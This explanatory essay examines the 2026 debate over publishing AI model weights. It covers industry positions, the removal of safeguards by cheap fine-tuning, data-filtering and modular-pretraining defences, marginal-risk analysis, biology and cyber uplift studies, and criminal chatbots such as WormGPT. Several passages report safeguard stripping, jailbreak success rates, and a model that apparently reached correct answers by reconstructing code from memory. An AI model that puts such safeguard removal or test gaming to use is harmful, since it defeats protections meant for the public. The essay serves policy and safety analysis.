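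The original 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI and Google had joined by about 27 July, when PPC Land put the total at 77. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave a total of 235 on 2 August, and a day later Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270, still without Anthropic. The growth shows how widely the industry opposed a ban, but signing did not commit a company to publishing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed.

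### Who gains from open weights?

Many signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits when more organisations can run them. Replit benefits from cheaper models, and Hugging Face benefits from having more models to host. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, but Forlini suggested it may have worried that the government would decide which models companies could offer.

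A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and some people without one also support publishing weights. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy Meta's business model, called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but said he was right about open-source AI and the dangers of centralisation.

### Meta's decisions after Llama 2

Meta is a useful test of how much commercial interest matters, because its interests changed. Its licence for Llama 2 was fairly permissive, but it restricted how people could use the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 was therefore not open source, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

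In July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also cited Meta's experience of building apps under Apple's restrictions. This was a business grievance, but customers of closed models make the same argument about depending on one supplier.

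Mark Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's new laboratory began to prioritise models that the company could keep private and charge for, according to The Star. By early 2026 Meta had seemingly abandoned open models, according to TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto*.

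Meta returned to publishing weights on 10 August 2026, when Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models". That day it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer with one consumer GPU. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that it came under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the company might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving a model away, and it may win developers who would otherwise build on a rival's.

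The much larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Zuckerberg had also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review each model against them. Meta published detailed test results in the model card, but released the weights before its full evaluation report.

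Meta published weights most freely when it had no models to sell, and became more selective once it did. Safety concerns could also explain why it pulled back in 2025, since Zuckerberg cited them at the time. But they don't easily explain why it later returned to publishing weights. The models of 2026 were far more capable than Llama 2, so a company worried mainly about misuse would have had more reason to withhold them, unless its safeguards had improved even faster.

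## What is the case against publishing weights?

Critics of open release are mostly worried about highly capable models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper with an early version of their case, acknowledged that open-sourcing had historically brought substantial net benefits but warned of a growing potential for misuse. The argument has five steps:

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them.
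2. It cannot see what people do with the model, or cut off those who abuse it.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
4. Some of the things a capable model can do help attackers more than defenders.
5. A developer should therefore keep the weights of a sufficiently capable model private until it has shown that publishing them is safe.

Supporters of open release generally accept that developers lose control of published weights and that current safeguards are easy to remove. They dispute whether attackers gain more than defenders, and whether a developer should have to prove a model safe before publishing it.

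### Losing control of a model

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, publishes weights itself but acknowledges this loss of control in a risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" and acknowledges that the developer can no longer trace a particular misuse to its source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the misuse of open models as a shared international concern, since the weights cross borders as easily as any other file.

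Some control remains after weights are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes takedowns by hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers. Takedowns and monitoring wouldn't stop a well-funded group with its own computers.

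Supporters of open weights agree that nobody is in charge of a published model, but they see this as a strength. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes their view that no single company can control who uses the model or how.

### How easily do safeguards come off?

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly changes which ones it answers and leaves its knowledge intact, so a little fine-tuning can undo the training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. Others found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

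Researchers also removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers. Keeping the weights private therefore did not guarantee that the protections would stay in place, but the developer of a closed model can screen customers' training data or shut the service down.

Later attempts to build tougher safeguards had limited success. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers tested them, even the best failed after several hundred training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights.

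By 2026 a model's size did little to protect its safeguards from removal. Adam Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in CTC Sentinel (2026) that large open models had lost their safeguards within days of release. Someone had even demonstrated this on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Removing safeguards gets harder as models grow, and it can damage their performance. But most attackers won't have to do it themselves because, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, one skilled team can publish a version without safeguards for everyone else to download.

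Hadley's organisation also graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were stripped versions, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were outright refusals, and in another 15% the model warned about the request and then answered it anyway. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, ranked safest, so good safeguards were not exclusive to closed models. In this pilot, the testers asked each question once and never argued with a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

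A model without safeguards is dangerous only if it is capable of doing harm. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested them by fine-tuning them for harmful uses, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Without one, the published safety results cover only the model with its safeguards on, and a determined attacker will remove those safeguards.

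### Can developers build safeguards that last?

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, on the idea that a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One model learned from ordinary text, and others learned from text without biology documents that could be relevant to weapons.

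The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a small language model to check flagged documents from the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material, with no measured loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it, lasting more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

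This is a large improvement, but the whole 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. Casper and colleagues warned that such attacks might cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training text.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone included it alongside the question, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person who can find the right document can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. Their tests measured factual knowledge in one field, and making a weapon requires much more than answering questions about biology.

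Filtering training data seems to work better for precise scientific facts than for general behaviour. In other experiments, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. Filtering may also work poorly for cybersecurity, because someone defending a network needs to know much of what an attacker knows.

Filters also remove useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of its target documents, though 56% of what it removed was harmless. Some developers accept such losses. The training data for Evo 2, an AI model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

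In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, presented a way to train a model so that a developer can later remove its knowledge of sensitive subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict the next token. Training then updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes entirely. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

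One test of this method used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data would have, and hostile fine-tuning recovered little of it. Because each module can be present or absent, one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model. When half the training data had no subject labels, the method worked better than filtering.

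A developer could publish the version without the virology module and give the complete version to approved laboratories. However, defenders who depend on public weights would also lose the deleted knowledge. For example, the open model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack of July 2026 might not have been much help if a cybersecurity module had been deleted from it.

The largest model that Roland and colleagues trained had 5 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Muse Spark Open. Removing the module made a bigger difference in larger models, which is encouraging, but without it the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they had supposedly lost. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, and the researchers had not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge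 in AI models* states that the company has not used the method in its products and may never do so. Some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

The strength of the case against publishing weights probably depends on how quickly defenders can respond. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness and can reuse the method, while defenders have to guard against all of them. But a software company can send a fix to millions of machines at once.

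*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this gap to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

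The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders. It also cautioned that open models might not match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it wrote with its American counterpart, placed Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, significantly below the most capable closed models. Hadley reported that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

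Open models were also cheap to run. On tasks that both could reliably solve, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5. Lower prices help small companies check their own systems but also let criminals attack more targets.

Defence looks harder in biology. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that sufficiently capable models might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defending against such an attack would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines. US regulators authorised the first of those vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world waited much longer for doses.

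The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But a model cannot make a virus by itself, so governments can also intervene at the physical steps, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Amodei was describing what future models might do and gave no evidence that any existing open model could do it.

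If defenders would need years to prepare for a biological attack, delaying publication by a few months would help much less against one than against hackers. Other developers might also publish equally capable models long before the defenders were ready.

### What Amodei proposed

After Anthropic declined to sign the industry's letter of 24 July, some people accused it of wanting to ban open models, and Amodei wrote his post in response. He said the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

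His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. The misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks came second. He asked for three measures:

- tighter controls on sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against "industrial-scale" distillation, which he said could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier
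- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed

The first two are mainly about China's progress, and Amodei wrote that whether the models were open was irrelevant to this concern. The most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. Only the testing directly affects the decision to publish weights. Amodei wanted the tests to settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open models safer.

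Tests can show whether a model helps someone design a virus, but they can't easily show whether hospitals and vaccine makers would respond in time, so they would answer only part of Amodei's question about attackers and defenders. He also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

### Replies to Amodei

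Two days later, Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that Amodei wanted to ban the conditions that make good open models possible. He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation "adds nothing on safety" and only hurts cheaper competitors. This is a fair point about misuse, but Amodei had proposed the crackdown to slow China down. Masnick also thought that mandatory testing could become box-ticking that only the largest companies could afford.

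Amodei responded to the worry about cost by proposing to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. A small team that built a highly capable model would still have to pay for the tests. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, called the exemption "the right structure" but said AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

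Others, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic would benefit if open competitors to its closed models became weaker or more expensive to develop. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic, which had complained about distillation, had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

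On the other hand, Amodei rejected a ban that he admitted would have protected American AI companies, and his tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. The technical case doesn't depend on his motives. Z.ai accepts much of it, and the idea for *Deep Ignorance* came from Stella Biderman, whose laboratory publishes open models.

Defenders of open weights also cite the failures and misuse of closed models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Mishcon de Reya noted that the company took around ten days to identify the problem. Closed weights can also be stolen, and a thief could run a leading model without its developer's controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

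These failures are good reasons to test and secure closed models but weaker reasons to publish weights, because a release gives everyone what a theft gives to one group. Mishcon de Reya's more serious objection was that capabilities spread anyway, so closed weights "may buy time" without changing the long-term outcome. The value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

### How much proof should a release require?

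Nobody can be certain that a model is safe to publish. When testers fail to restore a dangerous ability, someone else may still find a better method, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged about their own attacks. Requiring certainty would therefore amount to banning the publication of capable models. Amodei's demand for testing is milder, but he did not specify what result should stop a release.

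The open letter's signatories preferred to respond to demonstrated harms. Masnick agreed, arguing that attempts to vet technologies in advance have tended to work badly. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a society can notice and correct it, but it would be reckless for a pandemic.

As a middle position, Tse and colleagues recommended judging an open model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. If a model crosses one of their "red lines", the developer should suspend the release. For less serious risks, the developer can widen access in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, releasing it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group of users, and publishing it in full only after finishing its safety evaluations.

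At least one major publisher of open weights accepts that some models should stay closed. But Tse and colleagues left the exact thresholds to "holistic judgment", and under a voluntary framework the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is safe enough.

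## How much risk does an open release add?

A scammer can already use a search engine, a closed chatbot or any of the open models on the internet. Another open model helps the scammer only to the extent that it is better than the best of those tools. Researchers call the added harm the release's marginal risk. Narayanan and Kapoor used this reasoning soon after the LLaMA leak, pointing out that slightly weaker models had been available for years.

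*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out a method for assessing marginal risk, which it defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". Most of its 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

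### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their framework from computer security. For each type of misuse, an analyst should:

1. describe the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model
2. establish how much of this harm people can already do without open models
3. list the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws
4. give evidence of what open models add, in view of the existing risk and defences
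5. work out how easily society could defend itself against the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could run the same tools first. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models.

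Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose considerable marginal risk when used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. People had long used Photoshop for this, but an open image model fine-tuned on one person's face let non-experts do it easily. Prominent image models could run on an iPhone, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to target models tailored for abuse and the platforms that distribute the images.

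Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, one for each common type of misuse, and found six incomplete. The four on phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons had no evidence for the fourth step, which measures marginal risk. The researchers added that an incomplete study can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe, though it isn't necessarily flawed.

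The framework has limits, several of which its creators acknowledged. It doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control.

### How the baseline changes the answer

A simple formula captures the fourth step:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with the next best tool) × harm per success

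Suppose, using invented numbers, that scammers make 100,000 phishing attempts a year with a newly published model, 3% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1,000.

| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline tool | Rise with the new model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and copied templates | 1.0% | 2.0 points | $2,000,000 |
| Closed model that sometimes refuses | 2.5% | 0.5 points | $500,000 |
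| Older open model | 2.8% | 0.2 points | $200,000 |

The scammers do $3 million of damage a year in every row, but the share that the analyst attributes to the release varies tenfold.

For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the relevant baseline is whatever attackers would use if the weights stayed private. Here that is the older open model, because it works best. Web search is a better baseline for measuring how much risk language models as a whole have added. Comparing against the closed model shows the effect of publishing weights instead of offering the same abilities through a website, but the comparison is fair only if the analyst checks how well the closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed releases are inherently safer.

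The formula also uses the same number of attempts for both tools, but scammers may make more attempts with the new one if it is much cheaper. If attempts rose to 150,000 with the new model, yearly damage would be $4.5 million, compared with $2.8 million with the older open model. The release would then add $1.7 million instead of $200,000.

Prices do differ this much. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. (V4-Pro also got less far.)

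Even a tiny rise in attackers' chance of success matters when a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups try to start a pandemic, a model raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and each success kills a million people. The model would add an expected 10,000 deaths (10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000). No experiment with a few hundred volunteers could detect a rise that small.

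### Does a language model help a novice with biology?

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. They entered openly malicious prompts into the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and into a "Spicy" version tuned to stop refusing. The ordinary model usually rejected the prompts, but the altered one gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to get the virus. The study was one of seven that Kapoor and colleagues later checked.

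The exercise is good evidence of what happens when someone removes a model's refusals. But it had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it can't show how much more Llama 2 helped than a web search would have. Kapoor and colleagues noted that accurate information about dangerous pathogens was already available online, and they thought access to information might not be a major barrier to an attack.

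Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about future models. They concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded". They were extrapolating from one model, before the experiments with filtered training data.

In January 2024, the research institute RAND published a study that included the missing control, a group with only internet access. Teams of volunteers planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well, and experts graded the plans. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Kapoor and colleagues cited this study and an OpenAI trial as evidence that language models did not significantly improve access to the information an attacker needs. However, RAND compared only a small number of teams, so it could have missed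 a moderate effect. It also graded only plans, and an attacker with a workable plan would still have much to do to produce a working weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Over the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic material.

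About four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference was just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems most likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

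A trial of work done entirely on computers found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The trial used eight sets of problems, several of them about viruses. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding tasks, typically one each.

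The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the trial partly measured how well people can copy down a good answer. A good answer still helps someone who needs it, but copying it down doesn't show that the person can keep a cell culture alive. The two trials are therefore compatible. Language models helped novices a lot with knowledge and perhaps a little with laboratory work.

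Neither trial compared open models with closed ones, so they didn't measure the marginal risk of publishing weights. About 90% of participants in the computer-based trial reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models provide such information anyway, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds less risk. But the developer of a closed model can still tighten its filters later. The results from 2025 also can't establish how much risk the stronger models of late 2026 would add.

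### How far behind are open models?

UK AISI based its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag in cyber capability on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as closed models from four months earlier. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thought would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute considered the network test weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tried to maximise their performance.

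The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, reported similar results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found the model comparable to a closed model from February 2026 in cyber capabilities and to one from December 2025 in overall capabilities. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that the top eight models on one general leaderboard were all closed, with open models a few months behind.

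Defenders can use the lag in months between the best closed models and open ones to estimate how long they have to prepare, but it doesn't measure marginal risk. If progress speeds up, a lag of the same length covers a bigger difference in ability. A criminal may also have been unable to use the best closed model for hacking, because its developer screens requests and bans accounts. When an open model catches up, that criminal gains more than you would expect from the lag.

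### What did tests of gpt-oss find?

OpenAI directly measured marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

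They then compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 and with other open models. It performed worse than o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. It might have slightly extended what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model openly.

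A worst-case test like this can only reveal abilities that the testers manage to train into the model. The model card for Z.ai's next release, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from training after that base was complete. The extra training more than doubled the scores on tests of exploitation, the ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, another organisation with enough skill and computing power might have produced similar abilities from them, a possibility that the July tests of GLM-5.2 could not have revealed.

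### What did GLM-5.3 add?

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. CAISI tested the Chinese open model Kimi K3 on it in summer 2026, and Z.ai reported its own scores for GLM-5.3 in August.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
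| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3 scored well above the previous open leader and well below the best closed model. Different organisations ran these tests, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at the easier task of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, according to Z.ai figures that Baptista and Chen reported.

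On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests compared the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that spring and given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to a summary in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). The UK institute had cautioned in July that open models might not repeat the jump closed models made in April. On Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 nearly repeated it, with about the usual lag behind closed models.

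Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques for getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious people, though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was campaigning for mandatory tests, so it had an interest in this conclusion. CAISI, which has no products to sell, had reached a compatible conclusion on 17 September, when it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China put the cost of removing the model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. They also said that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind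 in cybersecurity.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026).

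Irregular also found that high scores on well-known software may overstate how much the model would help an attacker find new flaws. In separate tests, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which gave it a clue to what had changed or confirmed what it had already found. A model can't do this with private code it has never seen. Closed models also reconstructed code from memory, so the problem affects their scores too.

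For a criminal in August 2026, the next best tool was probably Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not block help with attacks either, according to The Decoder. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 is therefore smaller than a comparison with well-guarded Claude models suggests, but the rise from 32% to 54.4% on ExploitBench makes it hard to call negligible. These tests cover only the difference in capability. To estimate the added harm, an analyst would also need to know how many people attempt attacks with the model and how well real networks resist them, and neither is known. (The search for real incidents is a separate matter.)

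The results also cast doubt on the low risk rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave automated flaw-finding in 2024. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Closed models such as Mythos 5 support the first assumption for the organisations allowed to use them, but the second looks much weaker.

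### Can small additions become a large one?

In the invented phishing example above, a new model raised the success rate by 0.2 points over an older open model and added $200,000 of harm a year. If ten developers each published a model that improved on the last by that amount, each could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Together, though, they would have raised the success rate from 1% to 3% and the yearly harm by $2 million, the same increase shown by the comparison with web search.

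The most serious problem with using marginal risk to decide on releases is that each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of cautious decisions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved as a single step. Using marginal risk can also reward carelessness, because after one developer publishes a dangerous model, equally dangerous models from other developers appear to add no risk. OpenAI's finding that other open models already matched gpt-oss on most biology tests was relevant to its decision to release the model, but the next developer could cite gpt-oss in the same way.

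Defenders of the framework can reply that a developer controls only its own release, so withholding a model prevents nothing if someone else publishes an equal one. Hedlin observed that most of the capable open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese and argued that an American withdrawal would make the safety risks worse. The baseline would keep rising, and the United States would have less influence over how safe the models were.

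The baseline risk can also fall. When email providers improve their filters or software companies fix flaws, old tools work less well, so the total added risk may never reach the sum of the small additions. Kapoor and colleagues included future defences in their fifth step for this reason. They also allowed analysts to use other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

The reply is strong for a single developer whose rivals would publish anyway, but even then the developer makes the harm start sooner. In the phishing example, a company that publishes four months before a rival would have released an equal model adds about $67,000 of harm, a third of the yearly $200,000. The reply is much weaker for a government, or for a group of developers that could agree on a common limit, because their decisions affect the whole series of models. They need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline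 as well as with its predecessor, for example by measuring how much more a novice can do with the model than with the internet alone. Tse and colleagues' red lines are similarly fixed, because they depend on what a model can do and not on what a rival has already released.

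## Has the predicted misuse happened?

People have misused open models in most of the ways that critics predicted in 2023. The most serious well-documented harm has come from image generators, which offenders use to make sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent. Investigators have also traced criminal chatbots and computer break-ins to open language models. But they have traced such cases to closed models at least as often, and most of the attackers could probably have managed without published weights.

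### Spam and fraud

In March 2023, a user called "Last" announced a forthcoming chatbot for criminals, WormGPT, on an underground forum. It didn't depend on the LLaMA leak, because it ran on GPT-J, an open model that EleutherAI had published in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor, also in March 2023, cited GPT-J as having almost no record of misuse. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, reported that WormGPT went on sale in June for roughly €60 to €100 a month. It closed on 8 August, the day the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator.

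Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied 212 malicious chatbots from 2023 in *Malla*. Fourteen were services for sale, and the rest were projects that anyone could use on chatbot-hosting sites. WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months, but when the researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, they never received access to any of them.

Most of these services added little to a model that someone else had built. Lin and colleagues identified the model behind seven of them by reading source code, watching network traffic or training software to recognise each model's output. Six used OpenAI's closed models and one used a version of Llama 2 without safeguards.

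The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original tool was gone. Simonovich got access to two later versions and got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One sent its requests to Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's xAI. The other, whose Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. A newer toolkit, Xanthorox, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", but Google found that it relied on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

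| Criminal chatbot | Underlying model | How the seller got the model |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | Open weights |
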